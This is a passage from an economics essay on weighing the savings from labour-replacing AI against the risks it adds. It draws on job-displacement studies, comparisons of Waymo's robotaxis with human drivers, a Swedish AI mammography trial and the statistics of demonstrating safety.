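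These losses occur once, whereas the firm's saving recurs every year. If Masur and Posner's figures scale with pay, losing a $30,000-a-year watchman's job costs $60,000 on the narrow count and up to $156,000 on the wide one. The firm saves $26,000 a year, so the saving covers the loss after two to six years. Until then, none of the saving is left to offset extra deaths. A firm that stops hiring watchmen and waits for the present ones to leave avoids most of the loss, but its savings build up more slowly.

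### What displaced workers lose

The best-known evidence comes from Pennsylvania. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) used state records of quarterly pay from 1974 to 1986 for a 5 percent sample of the workforce. Among people who had worked for one employer since at least 1974, they compared 9,568 who left between 1980 and 1986 with 14,028 who stayed. To separate layoffs from resignations, they looked at firms whose workforce had shrunk by more than 30 percent from its late-1970s peak. Their model compared each worker's pay with the same worker's pay years earlier, then removed changes common to all workers in the same quarter.

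Workers who left shrinking firms lost an average of 25 percent of their yearly earnings in the long term. Their pay began to fall even before they left, and those who found jobs at similar firms still lost heavily. The sample excluded anyone who went a full calendar year without wages, so it misses some of the worst cases. It is also a poor guide to cheap labour, because it covered people with six or more years in a steady job, many of whom had a good deal to lose.

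Losing a job can reduce a low-paid worker's earnings for years. In *How Replaceable Is a Low-Wage Job?*, Rose and Shem-Tov (2023) studied full-time workers who earned $15 an hour or less, comparing those at firms that had cut their workforce sharply with those at similar firms that had not. The sample covered 230,000 workers at about 100,000 firms, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. Six years after losing a job, these workers earned 13 percent less than the comparison group, and their total losses exceeded $40,000. NBER's *The Effects of Job Loss on Low-Wage Workers* (2023) reports that people who had earned $15 to $30 an hour lost 17 percent.

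The better-paid group lost earnings mainly because their hourly pay fell. The low-wage group's hourly pay hardly fell, but they spent longer out of work, and when they had jobs they worked fewer weeks and shorter hours. An hour without work isn't a complete loss, because the worker can use the time for something else. After allowing for the value of that time, Rose and Shem-Tov estimate that a full-time job at $15 an hour is worth about $20,000 more to its holder than unemployment.

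Spread over six years of full-time work, or 12,000 hours, a loss of $40,000 comes to $3.33 an hour and a loss of $20,000 to $1.67. Society's saving from the $2 watchman would then be between $9.70 and $11.30 an hour, which is more than the $8 in the invented example but less than the firm's $13.

Older workers lose much more of their earnings when they are displaced than younger workers do. *Too fast to adjust* (2026), a study of how quickly the labour market can absorb AI, uses American survey data to calculate how much of their former weekly earnings displaced workers keep in their new jobs. Young workers keep 95 percent, prime-age workers 92 percent and older workers 74 percent. For a watchman who earned $15 an hour, that is $14.25, $13.76 and $11.10 respectively. The figures exclude workers who did not find another job.

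### What AI has done to jobs so far

Losing a job to technology may harm a worker more than losing it because an employer is failing. In April 2026 economists at Goldman Sachs identified the occupations that technology had hit hardest in each decade since 1980 and followed the people who lost jobs in them. According to Fortune (2026), those workers took about a month longer to find a new job than other displaced workers, and their pay fell by over 3 percent more when they returned to work. Many moved into more routine work because the technology that removed their jobs had also made their skills less valuable.

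Evidence on whether AI itself reduces employment is mixed. Goldman estimated that AI was causing a net loss of about 16,000 American jobs a month in spring 2026 and 11,000 by the end of May, mostly among young white-collar workers (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. Some of the trouble also began earlier, as the title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) indicates. But a finding of no clear effect does not rule out a moderate one. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026) examines 686 occupations between May 2022 and May 2025 and estimates a very small fall in employment where AI use is higher, with a margin of error that includes both a small rise and a fall three times as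 large.

AI may lower low-paid workers' wages before it takes their jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. Real wage growth fell after 2023 in the occupations that used AI most, and the bottom quarter of earners did worse than average. They found no effect on employment. A pay cut transfers money from the worker to the employer, so it adds nothing to society's saving. It also weakens the case for replacing the worker with AI, because the worker now costs less.

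*Wage Shocks and the Technological Substitution of Low-Wage Jobs* (2017), an older study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, is more reassuring. It found that when minimum wages rose, employers cut routine jobs that technology could do, such as cashiering, but individual workers lost little in the short run because other low-wage jobs were growing at the same time.

That result depends on other jobs being available. In the example, the watchman's time is worth $10 because another employer will pay $10 for it. If an AI system can do that other job for $2 as well, the market value of his time may fall towards $2, and replacing him would then save society almost nothing. The employer's saving does not reflect this. One firm can reasonably treat the $10 as fixed, but a government deciding about thousands of firms at once cannot.

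### Deaths among people who lose their jobs

Unemployment may also shorten lives. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched the Pennsylvania pay records to Social Security death records up to 2006. They studied men who had stayed with one employer from 1974 to 1979 and then left a firm that was shrinking by 30 percent or more. In the year after displacement, death rates were 50 to 100 percent higher than the men's histories predicted. Twenty years later they were still 10 to 15 percent higher. If the increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life. There was little effect on men close to retirement.

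Firms might lay off their sickest employees, which would make job loss look deadlier than it is. To check, Sullivan and von Wachter compared whole firms, counting the men who kept their jobs along with those who lost them, and the results were consistent with the main finding.

Suppose a 40-year-old man has a 2 in 1,000 chance of dying this year. Raising that risk by 50 to 100 percent adds 1 or 2 deaths per 1,000 such men. At the standard VSL, the added risk costs $14,200 to $28,400 per man, or $7 to $14 for each hour he used to work in a year. That would cancel most or all of society's saving of $8 an hour in the first year. In later years, the 10 to 15 percent increase would cost $1.40 to $2.10 an hour.

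These figures may not apply to a low-paid watchman in 2026. Pennsylvania was in a severe recession, and Sullivan and von Wachter accept that their results could overstate the usual effect. They report similar findings from Norway and Sweden but not from Finland. A more recent Dutch study, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality*, found that older men who lost their jobs when a firm closed were 0.60 percentage points more likely to die within five years, or about one extra death for every 167 men.

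Haveman and Weimer don't put a money value on these deaths because they think most of the studies control for too little to show that unemployment was the cause. That criticism applies less to Sullivan and von Wachter than to much of the literature, because their firm-level check answers the most obvious objection. Valuing these deaths at zero in the main estimate may be defensible, but leaving them out of a sensitivity test is hard to defend when the other side of the calculation counts every passenger.

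### The worker's own danger

Automation also takes people out of dangerous jobs. In the high-risk factories that Lee and Taylor studied, the death rate was 27.7 per 100,000 workers a year, which costs about $2 per hour worked. If the watchman's job were that dangerous and his next job were perfectly safe, replacing him would save society $10 an hour instead of $8, enough to offset one extra death among everyone else per 1.4 million hours.

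Only the difference in danger between the worker's old job and the new one counts. A driver who becomes a roofer may be in more danger than before. The analyst also has to avoid double counting. If dangerous jobs pay extra, part of the $15 wage is compensation for the danger. A worker who moves to a safer job at lower pay may be no worse off, in which case the firm's $13 is already the right figure and the analyst should not add the $2.

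The AI system also involves dangerous work, such as building its data centre and repairing its sensors. Viscusi and Zeckhauser make the same point about environmental clean-ups, where crews may spend thousands of hours around heavy machinery and toxic chemicals to remove a very small risk to the public. At $2 an hour, the system probably uses far less human labour than the watchman did, so the offset is likely to be small.

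### Do savings save lives?

Richer people live longer, and they spend part of any extra money on better food, medical care and safer cars. A policy that wastes money may therefore cause deaths, and a machine that saves money may prevent them. Suppose people spend 10 cents of each extra dollar on things that reduce their risk of dying, and $10 million of such spending prevents one death. Taking $100 million from them would then cause one death.

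Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, applied this reasoning to safety rules. According to the Mercatus Center, which published the paper, a rule that costs more than $99.3 million per life saved can be expected to increase deaths on balance. An update, *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, puts the 2019 threshold at $108.5 million, within a range of $83.1 million to $133.8 million. *Important question*, a commentary from the free-market think tank CEI, extends the argument to rules on the government's own use of AI. It assumes one death for every $75 million in costs, so a $1 billion rule would cause about 13 deaths.

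The argument is weaker than it first appears when applied to an AI system that is cheaper but less safe. The 2019 threshold is about ten times the VSL that federal transport analysts used that year. A system that just broke even on the ordinary cost-benefit test would therefore prevent about one death through its savings for every ten it caused directly. For its savings to prevent as many deaths as it caused, a system that saved $13 an hour could cause no more than one extra death per about 8 million hours, compared with one per 1.1 million under the ordinary test.

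The link from income to mortality is also uncertain. Sick people earn less, so some of the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor exists because poor health lowers income. Education or upbringing may affect both. Sullivan and von Wachter, who raise these problems themselves, found that larger earnings losses went with larger increases in mortality, but they say this does not necessarily mean that the lost earnings caused the deaths. They also cite a study of Swedish lottery winners, whose winnings did not depend on their health, that suggests money does improve health. Even so, an average across the population may be a poor guide to one deployment, because the effect depends on who receives the saving.

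A full cost-benefit analysis should not add the value of lives saved by higher incomes. A dollar saved is worth a dollar to whoever gets it, whether they spend it on a holiday or on new tyres, so adding the value of the deaths that the tyres prevent counts the same dollar twice. Broughel and Viscusi's threshold is useful for checking whether a costly safety measure saves any lives on balance. If a remote supervisor for the shuttles cost $200 million for each death prevented, the city could reject the idea without deciding what a life is worth.

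### Countries where labour is cheaper

In poor countries both wages and the VSL are lower, and which falls faster determines how much extra risk the rule allows. The usual formula is

*V*(poor) = *V*(rich) × (income ratio)^*e*

Here *e* is the income elasticity of the VSL, roughly the percentage by which the VSL rises when income rises by 1 percent. If a country has one-fifth of American income and everything in the watchman's case scales to match, he earns $3 an hour, his next job is worth $2, and the system costs 40 cents, so society saves $1.60 an hour.

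| Income elasticity | VSL | Hours per extra death at break-even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | $5.9 million | 3.7 million |
| 1 | $2.8 million | 1.8 million |
| 1.5 | $1.3 million | 0.8 million |

With an elasticity of 1, the saving and the VSL both fall to a fifth of their US levels, and the break-even risk is unchanged. With an elasticity of 1.5, the VSL falls further than the saving, and the rule allows more than twice the US risk. A company could then fail the test in Ohio and pass it with the same error rate in a poorer country because its victims there had less money. With an elasticity of 0.55, the rule is about twice as strict as in the United States.

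Viscusi and Aldy estimated an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6. The U.S. Department of Transportation uses 1 when it updates its figure for rising incomes. An elasticity above 1 is plausible at very low incomes, because a family that spends nearly everything on food and rent can give up only a small share of its income for safety. The evidence doesn't settle whether it is above 1 in the poorest countries, where studies are scarcest. Choosing 1.5 for such a country greatly affects how many deaths the analysis treats as acceptable, so the results at 1 and 0.55 belong alongside the results at 1.5.

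The example also depends on the system getting cheaper along with wages. Local staff might cost less, but chips sell at world prices. If the system still costs $2 an hour, the firm saves $1 an hour by replacing a $3 watchman, but society saves nothing, because the watchman's time is worth only $2. The rule then permits no extra risk at any VSL, though the firm still has a reason to buy the system.

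### When the machine is safer

The American debate over robotaxis in 2026 reversed this problem. Supporters said the cars were safer than human drivers and that opponents were holding them back to protect jobs. *Self-Driving Cars*, a July page from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, links to a video whose title accuses politicians of ignoring safety to protect jobs. Later that month, de Rugy (2026) discussed union opposition to the cars in *Why the Debate Over Life-Saving Vehicles?*

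If a robotaxi halves crash harm, the safety gain alone roughly offsets the loss to the driver it replaces. A full-time taxi driver who averages 15 miles an hour covers 30,000 miles a year. At 54 cents a mile for all crash harm, that comes to $16,200 a year. Halving it would prevent $48,600 of harm over six years, while a driver with losses like those that Rose and Shem-Tov measured would lose about $40,000 over the same period. If only deaths are counted, the gain falls to about $14,000, which is less than the driver's loss.

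A supporter of robotaxis who gives no weight to the drivers' losses leaves out a substantial cost. But the labour saving counts too. If a robotaxi saved its operator the same $13 an hour as the AI watchman, about a year and a half of savings would cover the driver's $40,000. Compensating the driver would then cost society much less than keeping the safer car off the road.

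## What the AI is compared with

The extra harm *h* in the basic rule is the AI's risk minus the risk of whatever it is compared with, so it depends on the comparison the analyst chooses. The robotaxi in the last example halved crash harm relative to the average human driver. It might be only slightly safer than a careful driver, but many times safer than the motor scooter its passenger would otherwise have taken.

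### One shuttle, five comparators

Suppose the city's shuttle drivers cost $18 an hour, while the automated system still costs $15 and kills six people in every 10 million hours. Suppose also, for simplicity, that dismissed drivers find equally good work at once, so society saves the full $3. At a VSL of $14.2 million, each extra death per 10 million hours costs $1.42 an hour.

The city could compare the system with its average driver, who causes four deaths per 10 million hours. That average includes exhausted and drunk drivers. A careful, sober driver causes two. An average driver assisted by AI, in a bus that brakes automatically when someone steps into the road, causes three, and the equipment costs 20 cents an hour. The cheapest improvement to current practice is a speed limiter, which costs 5 cents an hour and cuts deaths to 3.5.

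The city might also have no shuttles. Its residents would then walk or ride scooters, and nine of them would die on the trips that 10 million hours of service would have covered. They value the rides at $20 per hour of service. (All these figures are invented.)

| The AI system compared with | Deaths per 10 million hours | Saving per hour from AI | Extra harm per hour from AI | Net gain per hour |
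|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 4 | $3.00 | $2.84 | $0.16 |
| Careful, sober driver | 2 | $3.00 | $5.68 | –$2.68 |
| Driver assisted by AI | 3 | $3.20 | $4.26 | –$1.06 |
| Average driver with a speed limiter | 3.5 | $3.05 | $3.55 | –$0.50 |
| No service | 9 | $5.00 | –$4.26 | $9.26 |

In the last row, the $5 is what the rides are worth minus what the system costs.

The system is the same in every row, but it barely passes when compared with the average driver, fails against three other comparators, and passes easily when the alternative is no service at all. A company that sells the system has an obvious reason to prefer the last row, and a drivers' union the second.

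The baseline here is the average driver, but a cost-benefit analysis that seeks the largest net benefit must also consider ways of improving the present service. Compared with present practice, automatic braking gains the city $1.22 an hour, the speed limiter gains 66 cents and the AI system gains 16 cents. The city should therefore fit automatic braking and keep its drivers, even though the AI system is better than the baseline.

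The careful driver is an option only if the city can get careful drivers. Breath tests and limits on shift length might bring the average closer to two deaths, and if so, the analysis should include them and their cost. Otherwise, the careful driver is a standard of conduct, like those courts apply, rather than a prediction of who will be driving.

An average can also hide which workers the AI should replace. Suppose impaired drivers cover 10 percent of the hours and cause 22 deaths per 10 million hours, while the other drivers cause two. The average is still four. If the AI causes six, using it to replace only the impaired drivers would prevent 16 deaths per 10 million hours replaced, while replacing the others would add four. If most of the impaired driving happens on late weekend shifts, the city could automate those shifts and keep human drivers on the rest.

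### Waymo and the average driver

Driving offers the best real comparisons because police and insurers counted crashes before robotaxis arrived. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes over that distance with those that average drivers would have had in the same areas.

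| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Average human driver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | –82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | –82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | –95% |

The human crash rates come from police records for passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Waymo weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate, because the police get no report of about 32 percent of injury crashes. It counts its own crashes regardless of who caused them.

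The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, checked the comparison by a different method. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), used the crash reports that federal regulators require from every company with driverless cars. These include scrapes that no ordinary driver would report, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They decided that 22 percent were, or might be, serious enough. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower.

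Both comparisons find Waymo safer than human drivers, but they differ widely on how often humans crash. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' figure is 1.27. They covered the whole urban area and did not adjust for unreported crashes, so their figure is probably too low for the streets where Waymo operates. It is still useful as a stress test. Waymo's latest injury rate, 0.67, is 55 percent lower than Teoh and colleagues' human average of 1.49 across their four cities. At the national average of 54 cents of crash harm per mile, a 55 percent cut is worth about 30 cents a mile and an 82 percent cut about 44 cents.

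Waymo therefore has a lower injury crash rate than the average driver on city streets in the places it serves. Austin was the one exception in the IIHS research, with a crash rate 3 percent above the human rate, but that figure is based on two crashes. Waymo now reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 21 million miles in Austin.

The figures don't cover freeways or snow, so they don't establish parity with human drivers in those conditions. Waymo also does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a reliable comparison. At the rate in the IIHS data, average human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles.

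Some of the advantage in injuries exists because robotaxis are often empty, which is a real benefit but not a result of better driving. About half of the Waymos in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. Empty cars can't explain most of the difference, though, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by the same 82 percent.

### Careful drivers and assisted drivers

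Streetsblog USA objects in the headline of *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) that human drivers set too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues accept that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that a comparison with how well people *could* drive is equally legitimate.

Nobody can yet compare the crash rates of self-driving cars and sober, attentive drivers. Police know how many drunk drivers crash, but no one knows how many miles people drive drunk, or how many they drive sober with their eyes on the road. Waymo compares how well its software avoids collisions with a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver, but it has no crash rate for such drivers on real streets.

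To match Waymo, a careful driver would need 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the average driver by Waymo's benchmark, or 55 percent fewer by the IIHS one. Being careful does not prevent other people from running into her, and in the IIHS research, Waymo's car was probably not the main cause of 54 of the 64 crashes. Waymo is probably safer than most careful drivers too, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence comparing it with the average driver.

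The evidence is better for drivers assisted by technology. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance. For property damage, the reductions were 88 and 86 percent. These figures imply that drivers of the newer cars had roughly 20 percent fewer injury claims than the average driver, so comparing Waymo with them instead hardly changes its result. The choice of comparison would matter much more for a system only 10 percent safer than the average driver, because it would be more dangerous than a person in a newer car.

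The cheapest improvements to driving are often slower traffic, better road design and enforcement of existing laws. Waymo argues that society can have these as well as robotaxis, because private investors pay for the robotaxis. That argument is fair where a city only has to permit the cars, but not where it pays for the automated service from the same budget as its pedestrian crossings.

### Known faults in a system that is safer on average

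A robotaxi can be much safer overall and still do particular things badly. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), a November 2025 email to Waymo from the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, cited 19 occasions on which Waymos had illegally passed stopped school buses. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop driving at times when children were getting on and off buses. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update.

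The problem continued, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo with no one inside stopped for a bus that was loading children, then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with its signals on. The worker answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

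On November 9, 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had fixed the fault. Most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said it had finished updating its cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

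Waymos have other known faults. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns Waymos that may slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an inquiry.

The crash totals already include any injuries that these faults had caused by June, but they show little about the risk of a rare disaster that has not happened yet, such as a car hitting several children beside a bus. A good average safety record also doesn't justify leaving a cheap fix undone. The school district's request created another option, Waymo's service with a pause at school times. If the pause costs a few fares and removes even a small risk to children, it has a larger net benefit than uninterrupted service, however well both compare with human drivers.

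### Rivals that have not shown parity

Waymo's record is not evidence about other companies' cars. IIHS researchers found 41 police-reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, a General Motors company that stopped driverless service in October 2023. They could not calculate a crash rate because companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

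Tesla's robotaxi service is the most prominent newer rival. In July 2026 the company announced more than 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At the human rate in the IIHS research, average drivers would have had about 0.6 injury crashes over that distance, and more than half the time they would have had none. A record this short is weak evidence of safety, as was the shuttle's one-million-hour trial. The announcement also doesn't define "notable".

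Tesla makes stronger claims for FSD, the driving software in its customers' cars. The title of Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) summarizes the dispute as of June. Customers have to supervise FSD, so its crash record measures the safety of a human driver assisted by AI. It can't establish how safe the software would be alone, which is what matters when a robotaxi company removes the driver.

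The comparison also depends on road type. City driving is more complex than highway driving, so an average across all roads can look good because most of the miles are easy ones. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a pseudonymous critic of Tesla, notes that 42 percent of FSD miles in Tesla's October report were off the highway, up from 36 percent a year earlier. Motorhead also calculates from federal reports that crashes of both FSD cars and Tesla's robotaxis have grown faster than their mileage. Because this calculation comes from a pseudonymous critic, it is a reason to ask Tesla for better data but doesn't prove that its robotaxis are more dangerous than people.

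*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage data, because it compares the mix of crash types for every company that files federal reports. This can reveal what kinds of collision a system is prone to. But a company that has every type of crash twice as often as human drivers will have the same mix as they do. No one has yet shown that Tesla and the other newcomers are as safe as human drivers, and the next section discusses how much driving would settle the question.

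### AI in breast cancer screening

Researchers can randomly assign patients to a comparator, which gives medicine one advantage over driving as a source of evidence. The largest such test of a labour-saving AI is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening. The comparator was demanding because two radiologists read every mammogram in standard practice. In the other group, AI sorted scans into those needing one radiologist and those needing two, and marked suspicious areas. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial compared radiologists with AI-assisted radiologists rather than with AI alone.

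*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results for 105,915 women who joined in 2021 and 2022. The most important measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

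| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent and raised the number of cancers they found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. On the best estimates, AI-supported screening is both cheaper and safer, so there is no trade-off between cost and safety.

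The trial tested the more cautious claim that AI support was "non-inferior", with the limit set at 20 percent more interval cancers than standard practice. The best estimate was 12 percent fewer, and the margin of error ran from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, just inside the limit.

An AI could pass a test of this kind and still fail a cost-benefit test, because the 20 percent limit takes no account of how much money the AI saves. Suppose it saves $5 per woman, and each interval cancer adds one percentage point to a woman's risk of death, a harm valued at $142,000 or more. At the pessimistic end of the range, there would be 0.32 more interval cancers per 1,000 women, causing about $45,000 of harm for a saving of $5,000. At the best estimate, the fall in interval cancers would be worth about $30,000 on top of the saving. The higher share of cancers found makes the pessimistic end look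 unlikely, but a health service that relied on the word "non-inferior" would not know that such harm was possible.

The result also applies only to this way of using AI. A hospital would need a new trial if it dropped radiologists altogether or if it currently uses a single reader. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies breast screening and colonoscopy as the areas with the strongest evidence of benefit. Both involve spotting something in an image. The review treats open-ended diagnosis separately because it requires a clinician to assemble scattered information into an explanation and a plan, and an AI's success with mammograms is little guide to how well it would do that.

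### When "better than nothing" is a fair comparison

Supporters of cheap medical AI often compare it with no care at all. The comparison is fair if the patients would otherwise go without care, no better service is affordable, and the AI leaves existing care in place, but any of these conditions can fail.

Patients may still receive care when staff are short. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a lack of radiologists in screening programmes, many of which, including Germany's, require two readers for every scan. Women in these programmes still get mammograms. Without AI, they may wait longer for their results, or have their scans read by one person instead of two. It would be harder for AI to improve on either of these alternatives than on no screening.

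The third condition can matter most. In a hypothetical district with 10,000 sick people, 50 in every 1,000 come to serious harm without treatment. Care from a nurse reduces that to 10, and phone advice from an AI system reduces it to 20. At first, a nurse-run clinic sees 4,000 people and the other 6,000 get no care.

| | People seriously harmed if the clinic reaches 4,000 | If the clinic reaches 9,000 |
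|---|---|---|
| Clinic only | 340 | 140 |
| Clinic, with AI for everyone else | 160 | 110 |
| AI only, after the clinic closes | 200 | 200 |

Adding the AI reduces harm in both cases. If the health service then closes the clinic because the AI is cheaper, harm rises again. The district is still better off than at the start if the clinic had reached only 4,000 people, but worse off if it had reached 9,000, even though people who previously had no care are much better off with the AI. With these risks, replacing the clinic increases total harm whenever nurses were already treating more than three-quarters of the sick.

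If patients with minor complaints switch to the phone, a clinic may close without anyone deciding to close it, because fewer visits have to cover the rent and the nurses' pay. A cheap AI system can also prevent a better service from opening. If the government had planned to open a clinic in three years, "no care" is the right comparison only for those three years. An analyst who compares the AI with nothing should therefore forecast what will happen to the nurses, and count any patients who lose access to them as people for whom the AI is worse. Whether it is fair to give poor districts the AI and rich ones the nurses is a separate question about distribution.

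### The volume effect

All these comparisons hold the amount of service fixed. But people use more of a service when it gets cheaper, so total harm can rise even if each use is no more dangerous. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet expanded, even though its crash rate per mile fell.

Whether the extra use does harm depends on what it replaces. Suppose the city's shuttles reach exact parity, with four deaths per 10 million hours. The lower cost cuts fares, and service doubles from 10 million hours to 20 million, so shuttle deaths rise from four to eight. If the new passengers would otherwise have stayed at home, the city has four more deaths. If they would otherwise have ridden scooters, which kill 12 people over the same amount of travel, total deaths fall from 16 to eight. Total deaths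 stay the same if one-third of the new travel replaces scooter trips and the rest would not otherwise have happened.

The new trips also have value, so more deaths do not necessarily mean a net loss. Suppose fares fall by the full $3 an hour and passengers ignore crash risk when they choose how to travel. People who already used the shuttles gain $30 million. New passengers gain anywhere from nearly the full fare cut, if they would almost have paid the old fare, to almost nothing, if they barely find the new one worth paying. If they gain half the fare cut on average, that adds $15 million. The four extra deaths cost $56.8 million, so the city loses $11.8 million overall. The system fails the cost-benefit test, even though it is exactly as safe as the drivers it replaced, because its low fares create a lot of low-value travel. If 7 percent of the new travel had replaced scooter trips, the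 city would roughly break even.

If a robotaxi is safer than human drivers, total driving can grow more before crashes increase. By Waymo's comparison, replacing a million human-driven miles prevents 3.1 injury crashes, and adding a million new robotaxi miles causes 0.67, so about 4.6 added miles cancel the benefit of one replaced mile. The traffic growth needed to cancel the whole benefit therefore depends on how much human driving Waymo replaces. It would be 23 percent if Waymo replaced 5 percent of a city's driving, and about 460 percent if it replaced all of it. Waymo suggests that its service could increase crashes overall only if it raised total driving by more than 80 percent, but that threshold doesn't follow from its figures.

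*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports, from state data for the third quarter of 2026, that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. If a Waymo drives one empty mile for each mile with a passenger, it has about 1.34 injury crashes per million passenger-carrying miles. That is 64 percent below the rate for an average driver by Waymo's benchmark, but only 10 percent below it by the stricter IIHS benchmark. This comparison is right for a passenger who would otherwise have driven her own car, but too harsh on Waymo if she would otherwise have taken a human-driven taxi, because taxis also drive around empty.

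Recent guidelines recommend mammograms for more women in their forties and early seventies, and AI makes the extra scans cheaper to read. At the false-alarm rate in the Swedish trial, doctors would unnecessarily recall about 1,500 of every additional 100,000 healthy women screened. Standard reading would produce the same number of false alarms per scan, so these extra recalls don't show up in a comparison of the two methods. To decide whether the expansion is worthwhile, the health service has to compare screening these women with not screening them, and weigh the cancers it would find against the false alarms.

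## Estimating the risk when safety has not been shown

Once the city has chosen a comparator, it still needs the AI's death rate, which may be unknown for a new system. The human shuttle drivers in the example kill four people in 10 million hours. Ten million hours is more than 1,100 buses running day and night for a year, so luck has a large effect on the number of deaths in any shorter record.

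The city could misjudge the automated system's safety even after watching it for the full 10 million hours. If the system's true rate is six deaths over that period, there is a 29 percent chance that it kills four people or fewer and appears to match the drivers. If its true rate is four, there is a 21 percent chance that it kills six or more and looks dangerous. These figures come from the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events that happen independently. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between the two rates, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the city would need roughly 75 million hours.

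The typical error in a count of *k* events is about √*k*, so a count of four deaths has an error of about 50 percent and a count of 100 has an error of about 10 percent. A safer system causes fewer deaths, so it takes longer to measure its death rate to within a given percentage.

### The rule of three

A record with no deaths still sets a limit on how dangerous the system can be. If the true rate is *h* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is

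(1 − *h*)^*n* ≈ *e*^(−*hn*)

Statisticians usually look for the death rate *h* at which there would be only a 5 percent chance of seeing no deaths. Setting *e*^(−*hn*) = 0.05 gives *hn* = ln 20, which is just under 3. The 95 percent upper bound on the death rate is therefore about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

To show that a vehicle kills no more than 1.1 people per 100 million miles, the American average for 2025, a company needs about 270 million miles (3 ÷ 0.000000011) without a death. The city's one-million-hour shuttle trial, which had no deaths, gives an upper bound of 30 deaths per 10 million hours, more than seven times the drivers' rate. A system with a rate above that bound would have had less than a 5 percent chance of completing the trial without a death. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95 percent chance of being below the bound.

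Each death adds to the distance required.

| Deaths so far | Upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate of 1.1 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 270 million |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 430 million |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 570 million |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 700 million |

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using a slightly lower human death rate, they calculated that 275 million miles would be needed, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of nonstop driving at 25 miles an hour. Estimating a death rate close to the human one to within 20 percent would take about 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same 100 cars. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, then had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove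 their cars safe before selling them by test-driving alone.

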